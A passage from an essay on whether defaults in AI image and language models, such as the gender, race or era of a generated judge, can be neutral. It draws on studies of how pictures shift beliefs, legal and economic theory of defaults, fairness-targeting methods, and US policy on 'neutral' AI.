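Equal shares make little sense for time. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić used five centuries, from the 17th to the 21st, and five decades of the 20th, a choice they call "somewhat arbitrary". The list suited their purpose of comparing periods, but six of its ten periods fall in the 20th century, so equal shares would set 60% of all pictures there. Equal shares for every century since the year 1 would set about one in 21 portraits of a judge in the present century, and starting from the earliest courts would make that share smaller. Time has no natural division into periods, so Bertrand's paradox applies directly.

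Matching real-world proportions doesn't give a neutral default for era either, because the developer has to choose a date. Matching pictures of judges to the judges working today, for example, means choosing the present. Counting every judge who ever lived would avoid that choice, but nobody has the records, and few users would want the result.

When an image prompt doesn't specify an era, only the proportional rule gives a workable answer, because most photographs are fairly recent. When a prompt asks for facts, the same rule can give an outdated answer.

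### Which year do language models answer from?

In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) collected 20,148 questions whose answers had changed repeatedly between 2000 and 2023, and asked language models these questions without giving a date. LLaMa2's training data ran to September 2022, but its answers best matched the facts of 2019. The researchers suspect that the training data contained less about the most recent years.

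They then trained the model further on answers that were correct for a chosen year. Training on 2022 answers improved its score for that year by up to 62%, even though the questions still contained no date. Training on 2010 answers raised its score for 2010 to as much as 2.8 times the original. A developer can therefore choose, within limits, which year the model defaults to, and without this training it defaults to a year that nobody chose.

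A model may not even have a single current year. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues tested this by asking models what year it was and by having them continue phrases such as "In 1960 there". A year counts as past if the model is more likely to continue with "was" than with "is" or "will".

When the researchers stated a different date in the instructions, the year the models gave when asked changed to match in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by their verbs changed to match in only 1.7%. A model that has just given the year as 2030 may still write about 2028 as if it were in the future. The researchers mostly tested small open models, and larger ones may be more consistent.

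### Is the present day a neutral default?

The case for defaulting to the present day is very strong for factual questions. Someone who asks who the president is wants to know who holds the office now, and an answer that was right in 2019 may be wrong today, even if it accurately reflects the training data. If a model can't look up recent events, its answer should include how old its information is.

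Hardly anyone would object to this default, because the word "is" refers to the time of asking. The question therefore already specifies the date, and a model that answers for today is doing what the user asked rather than applying a neutral default.

The prompt "a portrait of a judge" has no verb and doesn't ask for a fact, so drawing a present-day judge means guessing what the user wants. That guess is usually right for a news site and often wrong for a publisher of historical novels. It is well justified when most users share the same purpose, but less so as their purposes differ. Even a user who wants a present-day judge hasn't said where, and the picture has to be set somewhere. The five models covered in *Exposing Blindspots* usually produced settings that looked like the United States.

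## Do defaults affect what people believe and do?

A system that draws a present-day American judge by default does no obvious harm. The judge doesn't exist, so the picture can't be wrong about them, and nobody has claimed that all judges look like this. A user who wanted a different judge can ask again. If that is true of every picture the system makes, its default may not matter much, and there is little reason to argue about whether it is neutral.

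A picture can change what people expect without containing an error. So although the objection is correct that a single invented picture needn't misstate anything, experiments are needed to find out whether it changes expectations. The same experiments test the "beliefs untouched" sense of neutral, in which viewers come away with the same idea of judges as before.

### Estimating who does a job

Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, asked Americans recruited online what percentage of the people in various occupations were women. Two weeks later they showed the same people eight pictures of each occupation, after altering the share of women in them, and immediately asked again. The answers fitted this equation:

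later estimate = 0.074 + 0.803 × earlier estimate + 0.070 × share of women in the pictures.

Someone who first estimated that women make up 30% of an occupation would be expected to answer about 31.5% after seeing eight pictures of men, and 38.5% after seeing eight pictures of women. Replacing one man with a woman therefore raises the expected answer by a little under one percentage point.

That effect is small, and people's prior beliefs mattered far more. Their first estimates were fairly accurate, so most of them had some knowledge to rely on. Because the second question came right after the pictures, the experiment doesn't show whether the shift lasted.

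### Unfamiliar jobs

Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, chose jobs that most Americans know nothing about, such as peruker (a wig-maker) and lapidary (a gem-cutter). They asked 130 people whether someone in each job was more likely to be a man or a woman, and most answers were "a man". Participants then saw image search results for the job, in which either 90% or 50% of the people were men. The researchers took these shares from Google's results for the word "person", which showed about 90% men in Hungary and Turkey and about 50% in Iceland and Finland. Some current image generators are at least as lopsided as the Hungarian results.

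Participants answered "a woman" 58% of the time after seeing the evenly split pages, compared with 31% after the mostly male pages. When choosing between a man and a woman applying for the job, they also chose the woman more often if they had seen an evenly split page. The researchers estimate that about two thirds of the effect on hiring came from the change in people's idea of who does the job.

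In a second experiment, with 137 people, the pages showed either 90% men or 70% women. Both kinds of page moved people's guesses towards the majority they had seen. A third experiment, with 128 people, gave similar results, including for hiring choices.

These shifts are much larger than the ones Kay and colleagues found, presumably because participants had little other information. They may better reflect how people form a first impression of a job than how they revise an existing one. The hiring decisions were also hypothetical, and participants made them in the same session in which they saw the pictures.

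### Pictures and words

Text can leave out a doctor's gender, so we might expect it to affect beliefs less than images do. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, tested this with 423 Americans. Each participant searched Google for either images or news text describing 22 occupations, then rated each one from −1 (female) to 1 (male). A control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars, before giving the same ratings.

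The researchers measured how far the ratings were from zero in either direction. Ratings were 0.06 further from zero after image searches than after text searches or unrelated searches. The text-search group differed from the control group, which ran the unrelated searches, by only 0.001. Some individual effects were larger than the average. People who had searched for text rated "model" at −0.32, while those who had searched for images rated it at −0.62.

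The pictures were more gendered than the text, but that may not be the whole explanation. Participants with pictures still gave stronger ratings (0.41) than those who had found a text description that gave a gender (0.35).

Participants also took a timed test of how readily they associated men with science and women with the liberal arts. The image group showed a stronger association than the control group, but its difference from the text group wasn't statistically significant. Three days later, only the image group still differed significantly from the control group, which is some evidence that an effect can outlast the session. Guilbeault and colleagues call these results suggestive because psychologists dispute the test's reliability and its scores varied more between their studies than the ratings did.

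### Generated pictures

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot prompted Stable Diffusion for a headshot of a financial manager, and 85% of the results were white men. In an experiment, 100 people looked at six photographs, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and clicked on the person most likely to be a financial manager. They did this 100 times with different photographs, then saw the generated pictures, three at a time for a second and a half, and repeated the task.

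Participants chose the white man 32.4% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38.2% afterwards. Among people who saw abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28.4% to 27.3%. A follow-up experiment gave the same result. But Glickman and Sharot didn't report testing a more varied set of financial managers, so their result doesn't show how such a set would affect people's choices.

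*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) describes a preregistered experiment in which inclusive sets of generated faces reduced people's racial and gender biases, and non-inclusive sets increased them. The researchers found no evidence that labelling the faces as AI-generated made a difference.

Glickman and Sharot told participants that the people in the pictures were invented, but the pictures evidently still influenced them. This weakens one defence of careless defaults, that everybody knows the people are invented. A label could still have an effect too small for the experiment to detect.

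Defaults also affect which pictures people use. A summary of *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content*, which covers five preregistered experiments with 2,994 American adults, reports that people made fewer biased choices when fewer of the AI pictures on offer were stereotypical. Making people aware of the stereotypes wasn't enough to prevent biased choices. Even people choosing at random would pick fewer stereotypical pictures if fewer were on offer, which may explain some of the improvement.

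Users can also undo some of a system's variety. When Kay and colleagues asked people to pick one of eight pictures for a business presentation, participants tended to pick one that matched the occupation's majority gender. So if a system offered four pictures of male nurses and four of female nurses, people would still publish mostly pictures of women.

### An attribute that nobody requested

Most of these experiments concern gender or race, but generated faces also differ in attractiveness. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) gave 27 image generators prompts that didn't mention looks. For all 23 generators with enough rated pictures, people rated the generated faces as more attractive, on average, than photographs of real people.

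The researchers then asked 570 Americans to assess applicants for a customer service job. Each participant saw eight applicants with ordinary photographs, retouched photographs or AI-generated faces, mixed in with twelve real candidates who were the same for everyone. People who had seen the generated faces put 72.5% of the real candidates through to an interview, compared with 77.4% for people who had seen ordinary photographs. They also rated the real candidates as less hireable and less trustworthy, by about 0.15 and 0.17 points. Retouched photographs had no such effect, and people who had seen them put 78.2% of the real candidates through.

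The AI faces weren't typical output, because Alvero and colleagues picked them for their looks. Earlier raters gave them an average of 5.75 out of 7, compared with 2.99 for the ordinary photographs. The retouching was mild, so its lack of effect doesn't show that heavier editing is harmless. It is also unclear what the result would mean for actual hiring. A company with ten interview slots will probably still fill all ten, and if every candidate seems slightly worse, the same ten people may get them.

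The effect of a default depends on what the pictures show and on which judgement people make after seeing them. Pictures of white male financial managers made people favour white men, but attractive faces made people think less of the ordinary faces they saw next, even though the written qualifications hadn't changed.

### From one session to daily life

These experiments show that pictures can briefly change people's estimates and choices, usually by a modest amount. The idea that these changes add up to lasting social change is an inference. Kay and colleagues draw it cautiously from cultivation theory, which holds that long exposure to television shapes what viewers believe about the world. Vlasceanu and Amodio also suggest that repeated exposure may have a cumulative effect. Glickman and Sharot say further research must establish how long the effect lasts.

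The effect of repeated viewing depends on whether each shift lasts. If each viewing moves a person's estimate 7% of the way towards the share in the pictures, and nothing moves it back, ten viewings will close about half the gap (0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.48 of it remains). If each shift wears off before the next viewing, the tenth viewing will leave the estimate no closer than the first did. The real process is probably somewhere in between, since people also meet actual doctors and watch television.

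One of Glickman and Sharot's other experiments gives some evidence that effects build up. Participants estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right, and also saw estimates from a program that always overestimated it. Over five rounds, the 50 participants' own estimates drifted higher. But this happened within a single experiment, and judging dots is very different from judging people.

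### Why scale matters

People worried about mass-produced pictures long before AI. Guilbeault and colleagues quote an 1861 lecture in which Frederick Douglass, the American writer and civil rights leader, predicted that cheap pictures would have "a powerful though silent influence" on later generations. Image generators make pictures even cheaper and can put one company's default into a very large number of them. Glickman and Sharot cite an estimate of 10 million users for Stable Diffusion alone.

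Suppose 1,000 editors each need a picture of a judge. If they hire different illustrators, some will tend to draw men and others women, and these tendencies will partly cancel out. If they all use the same image generator, the same tendency affects every picture. With the hypothetical generator described earlier, which drew a man 97% of the time, about 970 of the pictures would show men.

Each editor could defend their own picture, because none of the pictures would contain a mistake. But a reader who saw 20 of them would more likely than not see no women. If the pictures matched that imaginary country, where 70% of judges are men, the reader would almost certainly see some. The objection that a single picture misstates nothing is true, but it doesn't address the default, which is a property of all 1,000 pictures and which no editor chose.

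A small effect that lasts becomes important when many people see the pictures. If viewers forget the pictures within an hour, however, even a million pictures may do little harm. None of these experiments measured what happens when a whole population sees the same default for years.

### Could a default leave beliefs unchanged?

If a neutral default is one that leaves people's beliefs unchanged, an even split between men and women is a poor candidate. In Vlasceanu and Amodio's first experiment, evenly split pages reversed people's guesses, while pages with 90% men left them roughly unchanged and so were more neutral by this standard. But in the second experiment, pages with 90% men made people's guesses more male, so a mix that doesn't change one group's beliefs can still change another's.

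A simple model shows why this is hard to avoid. Let b be the share of women that a viewer expects, s the share in the pictures, and w the weight the viewer gives to the pictures. The new belief is (1 − w)b + ws, so the change is

w(s − b).

Pictures leave a viewer's estimate unchanged only if the viewer ignores them or already expects exactly what they show. Suppose one viewer thinks that 20% of judges are women and another thinks 60% are. If 40% of the judges in the pictures are women, and each viewer moves 7% of the way toward that figure, the first viewer's estimate rises by 1.4 percentage points and the second's falls by 1.4. The average of the two estimates is still 40%, but both estimates have changed. Any other mix of pictures would also change at least one of them, because the two viewers started with different expectations.

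Even if a system gives each viewer the mix they already expect, its pictures can make that expectation harder for real evidence to change. Suppose someone thinks that 70% of judges are men because seven of the ten judges they have met were men. They then see ten generated judges, seven of them men, and treat these like judges they have met. Their estimate is still 70%, but it now rests on 20 examples instead of ten. If they later meet ten female judges, their estimate will fall to 47% (14/30). Without the pictures, it would have fallen to 35% (7/20).

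Text that leaves the attribute out probably comes closest to a default with no effect. In Guilbeault and colleagues' experiment, people who had searched for news text rated occupations, on average, almost exactly as the control group did. But a realistic portrait can't leave the attribute out, and text that does leaves stereotypes as they were. Someone who believes that 10% of American doctors are women will go on believing it, although the figure is 38.7%. A developer could be neutral in this way in some texts, but would still have to decide whether to leave a false belief uncorrected.

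## If no default is neutral, how can one be chosen and defended?

Even if no default is neutral, a developer can still defend one as better than another. When a change in American tax law let employees pay for parking at work out of untaxed income, the University of Chicago had to decide what would happen to people who never returned a form. It could move them to the cheaper arrangement or leave them on the old one. Neither default was neutral, because either would affect what they paid. But the cheaper arrangement was clearly the better default, since it seems that every employee would have preferred it, as Sunstein and Thaler (2003) point out in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*.

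Choosing a default for portraits of judges is rarely that easy, but some defaults are still indefensible. In the invented example from the start, men were 97% of the judges the untouched model drew, 85% of those in the training pictures and 70% of real judges, while an even split would make them 50%. A default of 10% men would be further from all four figures than a default of 50%. People who disagree about which figure is right can therefore agree that 10% is worse than 50%.

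Choosing is harder when each possible default has something in its favour. Lawyers and economists faced such choices long before image generators existed.

### Gaps in contracts

When two firms sign a contract and forget to cover something, a court may have to fill the gap. Courts usually supply the term that most firms in that position would have wanted, so that most of them don't have to write it down. Ayres and Gertner (1989) argued in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* that courts should sometimes supply a term the parties would not want, to push them to state what they do want. They called this a penalty default.

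American sales law has both kinds of default. If a contract for bricks omits the price, a court can supply a reasonable one. If it omits the quantity, the court will generally refuse to enforce it, which amounts to setting the quantity at zero. Neither party wants a contract for zero bricks, so they write the quantity down. They can do that easily when they sign, while a court could only guess later.

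For "a portrait of a judge", the usual approach would be to draw whatever most users would ask for if they specified. If 60% of them would ask for a man, the system would draw a man 100% of the time, because a man is the best guess for each user. The same approach doesn't cause this problem in contract law, because people don't form impressions of what buyers look like from contracts.

Following the majority can also leave users less satisfied on average. Suppose 70% of users want a picture of a man but lose only one point of satisfaction if they get a woman, while 30% want a woman and lose six points if they get a man. Always drawing a man then lowers satisfaction by an average of 1.8 points per picture (0.3 × 6), while always drawing a woman lowers it by 0.7 (0.7 × 1). Legal scholars have defended default terms that only a minority wants on similar grounds, for example where the majority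 can change the term more cheaply.

A penalty default for the judge might be a grey silhouette, which the system would replace with a face once the user had said more. This would work on someone who has a particular judge in mind and hasn't bothered to describe her. But unlike a buyer of bricks, who nearly always knows how many he needs, many users have no particular judge in mind, and the silhouette would penalize them for leaving out details they don't have.

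People also leave some gaps deliberately. Firms may leave a term out of a contract because they can't agree on it and prefer an incomplete deal to none. A user may leave the judge's age open because she wants to see what the model produces, and a varied set of pictures would suit her better than the majority's choice or a silhouette.

The main difference is who is affected. A contract mostly affects the people who signed it, but a published portrait also affects the people who see it, and perhaps those whom such pictures regularly leave out, even though none of them wrote the prompt. A rule based on what most users want gives these people no weight.

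### The order of food in a cafeteria

Sunstein and Thaler imagine a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever comes first in the line. She could arrange the food at random, or she could arrange it to make customers better off, to make them as fat as possible, or to give them what they would have chosen on their own. Sunstein and Thaler doubt that anyone would recommend the random or the fattening arrangement. Giving people what they would have chosen is hard when their choices depend partly on the arrangement, even though it sounds respectful.

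Sunstein and Thaler have good evidence that people tend to keep defaults. When one company began to enrol new employees in its pension plan automatically, initial enrolment rose from 49% to 86%. Most of those enrolled automatically kept the standard saving rate of 3% of pay, which fewer than 1% of employees had chosen before. In New Jersey, the standard car insurance was cheaper and excluded the right to sue, and about 20% of drivers paid extra to get that right. In Pennsylvania, where the standard policy included that right, 75% of drivers kept it. Sunstein and Thaler see no reason to think that drivers in the two states wanted such different things.

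Adding a word to a prompt is easier than changing a pension, so people may be less likely to keep the defaults for pictures. But users have to notice that the system made a choice before they can change it. If most people accept a picture of a male judge, that is weak evidence that they wanted the judge to be male.

Requiring people to choose doesn't avoid the problem, because the employer or developer has to decide to impose that requirement. Some people would rather not choose, and the requirement also changes the outcome. In the pension studies, it produced more enrolment than waiting for people to sign up, but less than automatic enrolment.

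Sunstein and Thaler advise choosing the default that will leave people best off and letting them opt out easily. Easy opt-out carries over well to pictures, but the advice to leave people best off is harder to apply. An employee who saves too little ends up poor, whereas many of the reasons for changing an image default concern people other than the user, such as a child who sees the poster. Sunstein and Thaler suggest that defaults could also serve vulnerable third parties, which they call "libertarian benevolence". But they accept that evidence alone won't settle contested questions of value, such as whether people are better off marrying young. Whether a child is better off seeing judges as they are now or as they might become seems to be another such question.

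### Letting the user declare a target

Another approach is to let the user say what mix the pictures should have, and then check whether they have it. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, built a system that does this with existing image models. It has four steps:

1. The user chooses a target distribution, such as equal shares, the statistics for a particular country or a mix of their own.
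2. If the target depends on statistics, a language model supplies the figures, along with its sources and a confidence score.
3. The software splits the prompt into several, such as "a doctor who is Asian", and divides the pictures among them in the target's proportions.
4. Another program estimates the skin tone of each face, and the software keeps a record of the target, the sources and the results.

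In Nizam and Davis's example for a doctor, the language model's figures are 55.2% white, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other, with a confidence of 0.82. If the pictures matched these figures, about three in 50 would show a Black doctor, compared with 12 or 13 under equal shares. Nizam and Davis also tested a compromise that averages these figures with equal shares. For Black doctors that gives (5.8 + 25) / 2 = 15.4%, or about eight pictures in 50. There is no mathematical reason to prefer the halfway point, and the software can use any other weighting.

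The researchers tested the system on 36 prompts. Thirty of the prompts named jobs, which were grouped into three levels of prestige, and the other six were descriptions such as "a smiling person" and "a person suspected of a crime". Most of the tests used Realistic Vision, a version of Stable Diffusion. They repeated the equal-shares test for the 30 jobs on SDXL Turbo, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL·E 2.

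Without a target, 69% of the people Realistic Vision drew in high-prestige jobs had the second-lightest of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, and under 2% had one of the two darkest. In low-prestige jobs, over 48% had one of the two darkest. With a target of equal shares, 27% of the people in high-prestige jobs had the second-lightest type, and 30% had one of the two darkest.

Nizam and Davis sorted the faces into light, medium and dark, and scored the remaining error as

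Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²,

where p is the share observed in each band and q is the target. This is 0 for a perfect match with equal shares and 0.67 if everyone falls in one band. The average for Realistic Vision fell from 0.129 to 0.030, and the average for SDXL Turbo fell from 0.147 to 0.013. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL·E 2 started much closer to equal shares and also improved.

The check at the end matters because editing prompts can produce results far from the target. EntiGen, an earlier method that also edits prompts, gave dark skin to 77.9% of the people in high-prestige jobs and 92.9% of those in low-prestige jobs, when the target was a third. Nizam and Davis suggest that captions in the training data rarely mention light skin, so asking for it has little effect, while asking for dark skin has a strong effect.

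Their own check is inexact for jobs, though, because the targets are shares of racial groups but the program measures skin tone, which doesn't correspond exactly to race. The measurements can show that the pictures moved in the expected direction, but not that 5.8% of the doctors are Black. The "equal" target for jobs also depends on the language model, because it divides the pictures among whichever groups the model listed.

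### A fallback called "demographically neutral"

When the language model has no reliable statistics for a prompt, such as "a smiling person", the system gives each of the six Fitzpatrick skin types an equal share, about 16.7%. Users can replace this equal split with another target, or apply it to any prompt to get what Nizam and Davis call "demographically neutral" pictures.

"Neutral" is a misleading name for equal shares of the six Fitzpatrick skin types. Dermatologists use the Fitzpatrick scale to classify how skin reacts to the sun, and its types aren't equally common in the world or in any particular country. Nizam and Davis also report results on the ten-step Monk scale, and equal shares of six types needn't be equal shares of ten. "Neutral" here seems to mean only that the system used no outside statistics. Elsewhere in the paper, they correctly write that "Any target distribution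 is normative", which includes equal shares.

Nizam and Davis decline to use American arrest statistics for "a person suspected of a crime", because the figures partly reflect how the police work. Most people would probably agree with that choice, but workforce figures also partly reflect unequal schooling and hiring, and the system uses those for doctors. There may be a good reason to treat the two differently, such as the greater harm in picturing a group as criminals, but declaring a target doesn't justify the difference.

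Zheng and colleagues, who set out the four commitments behind a target, make a similar complaint. They cite Nizam and Davis's system among recent work that steers models towards a target without justifying it. Nizam and Davis could fairly reply that they claimed only to make the choice of target visible, not to find the correct one. That visibility is useful because a user who can read "equal shares by skin type" in a record has something specific to object to. Users of DALL·E 2 lacked this when OpenAI was adding words to their prompts without showing them the changes.

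### Meeting a target almost exactly

Prompts alone don't guarantee the target mix, because models don't always follow them. *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing* (Jiang, Austern and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that corrects the mix afterwards by choosing among finished pictures. In its simplest form, the software picks a value at random from the target mix, such as "woman". It then requests pictures until it gets one of a woman, and shows the user that one.

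The result matches the target exactly over many runs, whatever the model's own habits, provided that the model sometimes draws each kind of person and that the labels are right. The price is the pictures it throws away. To show one picture, the software needs an average of

Σ qᵢ / pᵢ

attempts, where q is the target share and p is the model's own share. For the imaginary model that draws a man 97% of the time, an even split costs 0.5/0.97 + 0.5/0.03 ≈ 17.2 attempts per picture. A target of 30% women costs about 10.7. Almost all of this is the cost of waiting for a woman. Jiang and colleagues also have cheaper versions that stop early and accept a small mismatch.

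They tested these on portraits of people who work in healthcare, with a target of equal shares for 16 categories (two genders, two age groups and four racial groups). When the prompt did not mention gender, age or race, one of the three models, HiDream, produced only three of the 16 categories in 1,000 pictures, all of them young women. When the prompt told HiDream to pick a category at random, it produced five, again all women. Selection cannot add the missing categories, because it can only choose among pictures the model makes.

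The researchers therefore had their own software pick the category at random and name it in the prompt. HiDream then drew the requested category 97.4% of the time, and all 16 categories appeared. Selecting from these pictures removed nearly all of the remaining mismatch. For sets of 50, HiDream and Qwen-Image had to generate about 3.1 pictures for each one returned, and Flux had to generate 5.1. For photographs of three people, HiDream produced the requested combination only 21.9% of the time, and a close match to the target took nearly 12 generated pictures for each one returned.

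A set of portraits can match the target and still have little variety. Jiang and colleagues ran the portraits through face-recognition software, counting each picture as a different person. The software matched two pictures from the same category as the same person 94.7% of the time for HiDream, 83.0% for Qwen-Image and 3.7% for Flux. HiDream's 50 portraits could therefore include three or four from each of the 16 categories and still show not many more than 16 recognisably different faces. The method deliberately leaves the pictures within each category as the model makes them, so it can't fix this unless someone adds more attributes to the target.

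### Who should set the target?

Jiang and colleagues take no position on which target is best, and their method would work equally well for a bad one. To see how far their system would go, Nizam and Davis tested a target of 80% Black people, 10% Indian, 5% white and 5% Asian for high-prestige jobs. In the results, 86% of the faces had the darkest skin type. They warn that someone could use such a system to exclude people. Software can now meet a wide range of targets, so the disagreement is mostly about who gets to set them.

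When the right setting depends on what the pictures are for, the user has the best claim to choose it, because only the user knows the purpose. A journalist can ask for pictures that match the actual workforce, and a teacher can ask for equal shares of each group. But the evidence on pensions and insurance suggests that most users will keep the initial setting, so whoever picks it will determine what most of the pictures show.

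At present the developer usually chooses the default, and can at least measure the results. But a company answers to its customers and owners more than to the people its pictures leave out. A public vote would give those people a say, but somebody would have to decide which public votes. A poll of Americans would determine how judges look in the pictures Norwegians see. A majority could also vote to leave out the small groups that deliberate variety is meant to include. A government can claim a mandate and make companies comply, but it has an interest in how its own judges, soldiers and police look, which is a reason to be cautious about letting it set each group's share.

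A default is probably most defensible when the developer publishes it along with its measurements, users can easily change it, and outsiders can check both the default and the measurements. The default still wouldn't be neutral, but a bad one would be easier to detect and change.

### Guessing from what the user is like

Personalisation seems to avoid the need for a single default, because the system can aim for what each user wants. It can improve results without asking the user anything. In the earlier example of a user with a particular gender in mind, guessing a man had a 70% chance of being right and an expected rating of 8.2 out of 10. If the user's history raised the chance of a correct guess to 90%, the expected rating would rise to 9.4.

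A system that learns from users' past choices can mistake the effect of an old default for a preference. From the insurance records, it would infer that people in Pennsylvania value the right to sue far more than people in New Jersey, though the form they received is the more likely explanation. Similarly, if a user accepted ten male judges because the old default supplied them, the system may infer that the user prefers male judges and keep supplying them.

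Another problem with guessing from a user's name, language or location is that it treats the user as a typical member of a group. A woman in Seoul who asks for a picture of judges might get Korean women, when she wanted to illustrate a history of the English courts. Personalisation also makes the default harder to inspect. An auditor can run the same prompt 1,000 times on a system that treats everyone alike, but would need to imitate many different users to test a personalised one.

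### Getting closer to neutral

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible—But Here Is How to Approximate It*, Fisher and colleagues (2025) argue that neutrality is still worth aiming for when language models discuss politics, even though complete neutrality is impossible and not always desirable. They take from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight techniques for getting closer to it. For instance, a model can decline to take a side, present several reasonable views, or disclose its slant. People could also choose among models with different leanings, so that no single model has to be neutral. Several of these techniques also apply to image models, which can produce a varied set of pictures where a language model would present several views.

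The obvious objection is that a developer can't make a default more neutral without saying what neutral is. The invented figures for judges show when this matters. If a developer reduces the share of men from 97% to 85%, it moves closer to the share in the training pictures, the share in the real profession and an even split. People who hold any of those standards should count that as progress, and only someone who wants the model left alone has grounds to object. But if the developer later reduces the share from 70% to 50%, it moves towards an even split and away from the other two standards, so people who hold different standards will disagree about whether the pictures have become more neutral.

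The idea of approximate neutrality therefore works well for judging extreme defaults, but it doesn't help where reasonable standards disagree. It is still useful in many cases because current systems' defaults are often extreme, as with the image models that drew almost no women as installers.

Even-handedness can also mislead. Giving equal space to two views misleads readers when the question has a known answer, which is a familiar complaint about journalism. And a company that describes its product as approximately neutral may discourage people from asking which standard the product approximates.

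### The American order on "woke AI"

The United States government requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be neutral. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, of 23 July 2025, sets two principles for these models. The first, truth-seeking, requires them to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and to prioritise historical accuracy. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of dogmas such as DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into the outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

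One of the order's complaints is about a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the founding fathers in pictures. Critics had made similar complaints about Gemini. But the order defines the models it covers as those that answer in natural language, and leaves to further guidance how agencies should decide whether to apply its principles to other kinds of model. A model that only generates images is therefore not automatically covered, although some of the order's main examples involve pictures.

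The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing, issued its guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procurement policies. Agencies must write the two principles into contracts for language models and obtain documents from the vendor, such as a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model. Users must also have a way to report outputs that break the principles. Because the principles bind companies through these contracts, they don't directly govern what a company sells to other customers. A later president could also withdraw the order.

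Suppose an agency asks a covered model for a short story about a judge. The truth-seeking principle barely applies, because the agency hasn't asked for a fact and an invented judge can't be inaccurate. How the neutrality principle applies depends on the word "intentionally". A developer that didn't intervene has arguably encoded nothing, even if 97% of the model's judges came out as men, but an official could call it an ideological judgement if the developer trained the model to make half of them women. Read this way, the order uses the hands-off sense of neutral and treats whatever the data and filters produced as the baseline.

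The order can also be read in other ways. A developer that trained the model to write 70% men, to match the profession, could say it was correcting an error. A developer that measured the 97% and decided to keep it would also be acting intentionally, so an official from a different administration could use the order's wording against it. The exception for judgements that users can readily see may matter most in practice. A developer that publishes its target distribution and its reasons would have a good argument that it complies, whichever target it chose. Disclosure is then the order's most workable requirement, and companies could meet it without anyone deciding what counts as neutral.

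### What developers tell their models

Developers' published rules for how their models should behave deal more directly with missing details. OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells its models to look for the intention behind a request and to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. It also makes an objective point of view the default. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and respect standards that the user hasn't stated. For example, someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from. On political topics, Claude should by default be even-handed and prefer neutral terms to loaded ones.

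These instructions are sensible and resemble the court's approach to a contract with a gap, since the model tries to supply what this user would have wanted. If the user cares about accuracy, the instructions would rule out a story in which a British judge bangs a gavel, because English judges don't use gavels. They help much less with the judge's gender. Neither document sets a percentage for each gender, and if the user has no preference, the model has nothing to infer.

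The rules also apply to one reply at a time, so a model could follow them in every story and still always make the judge a man. To prevent that, a developer would need a rule covering many replies together that specified which attributes should vary, over what set of requests, and how far the shares could drift before someone had to intervene.
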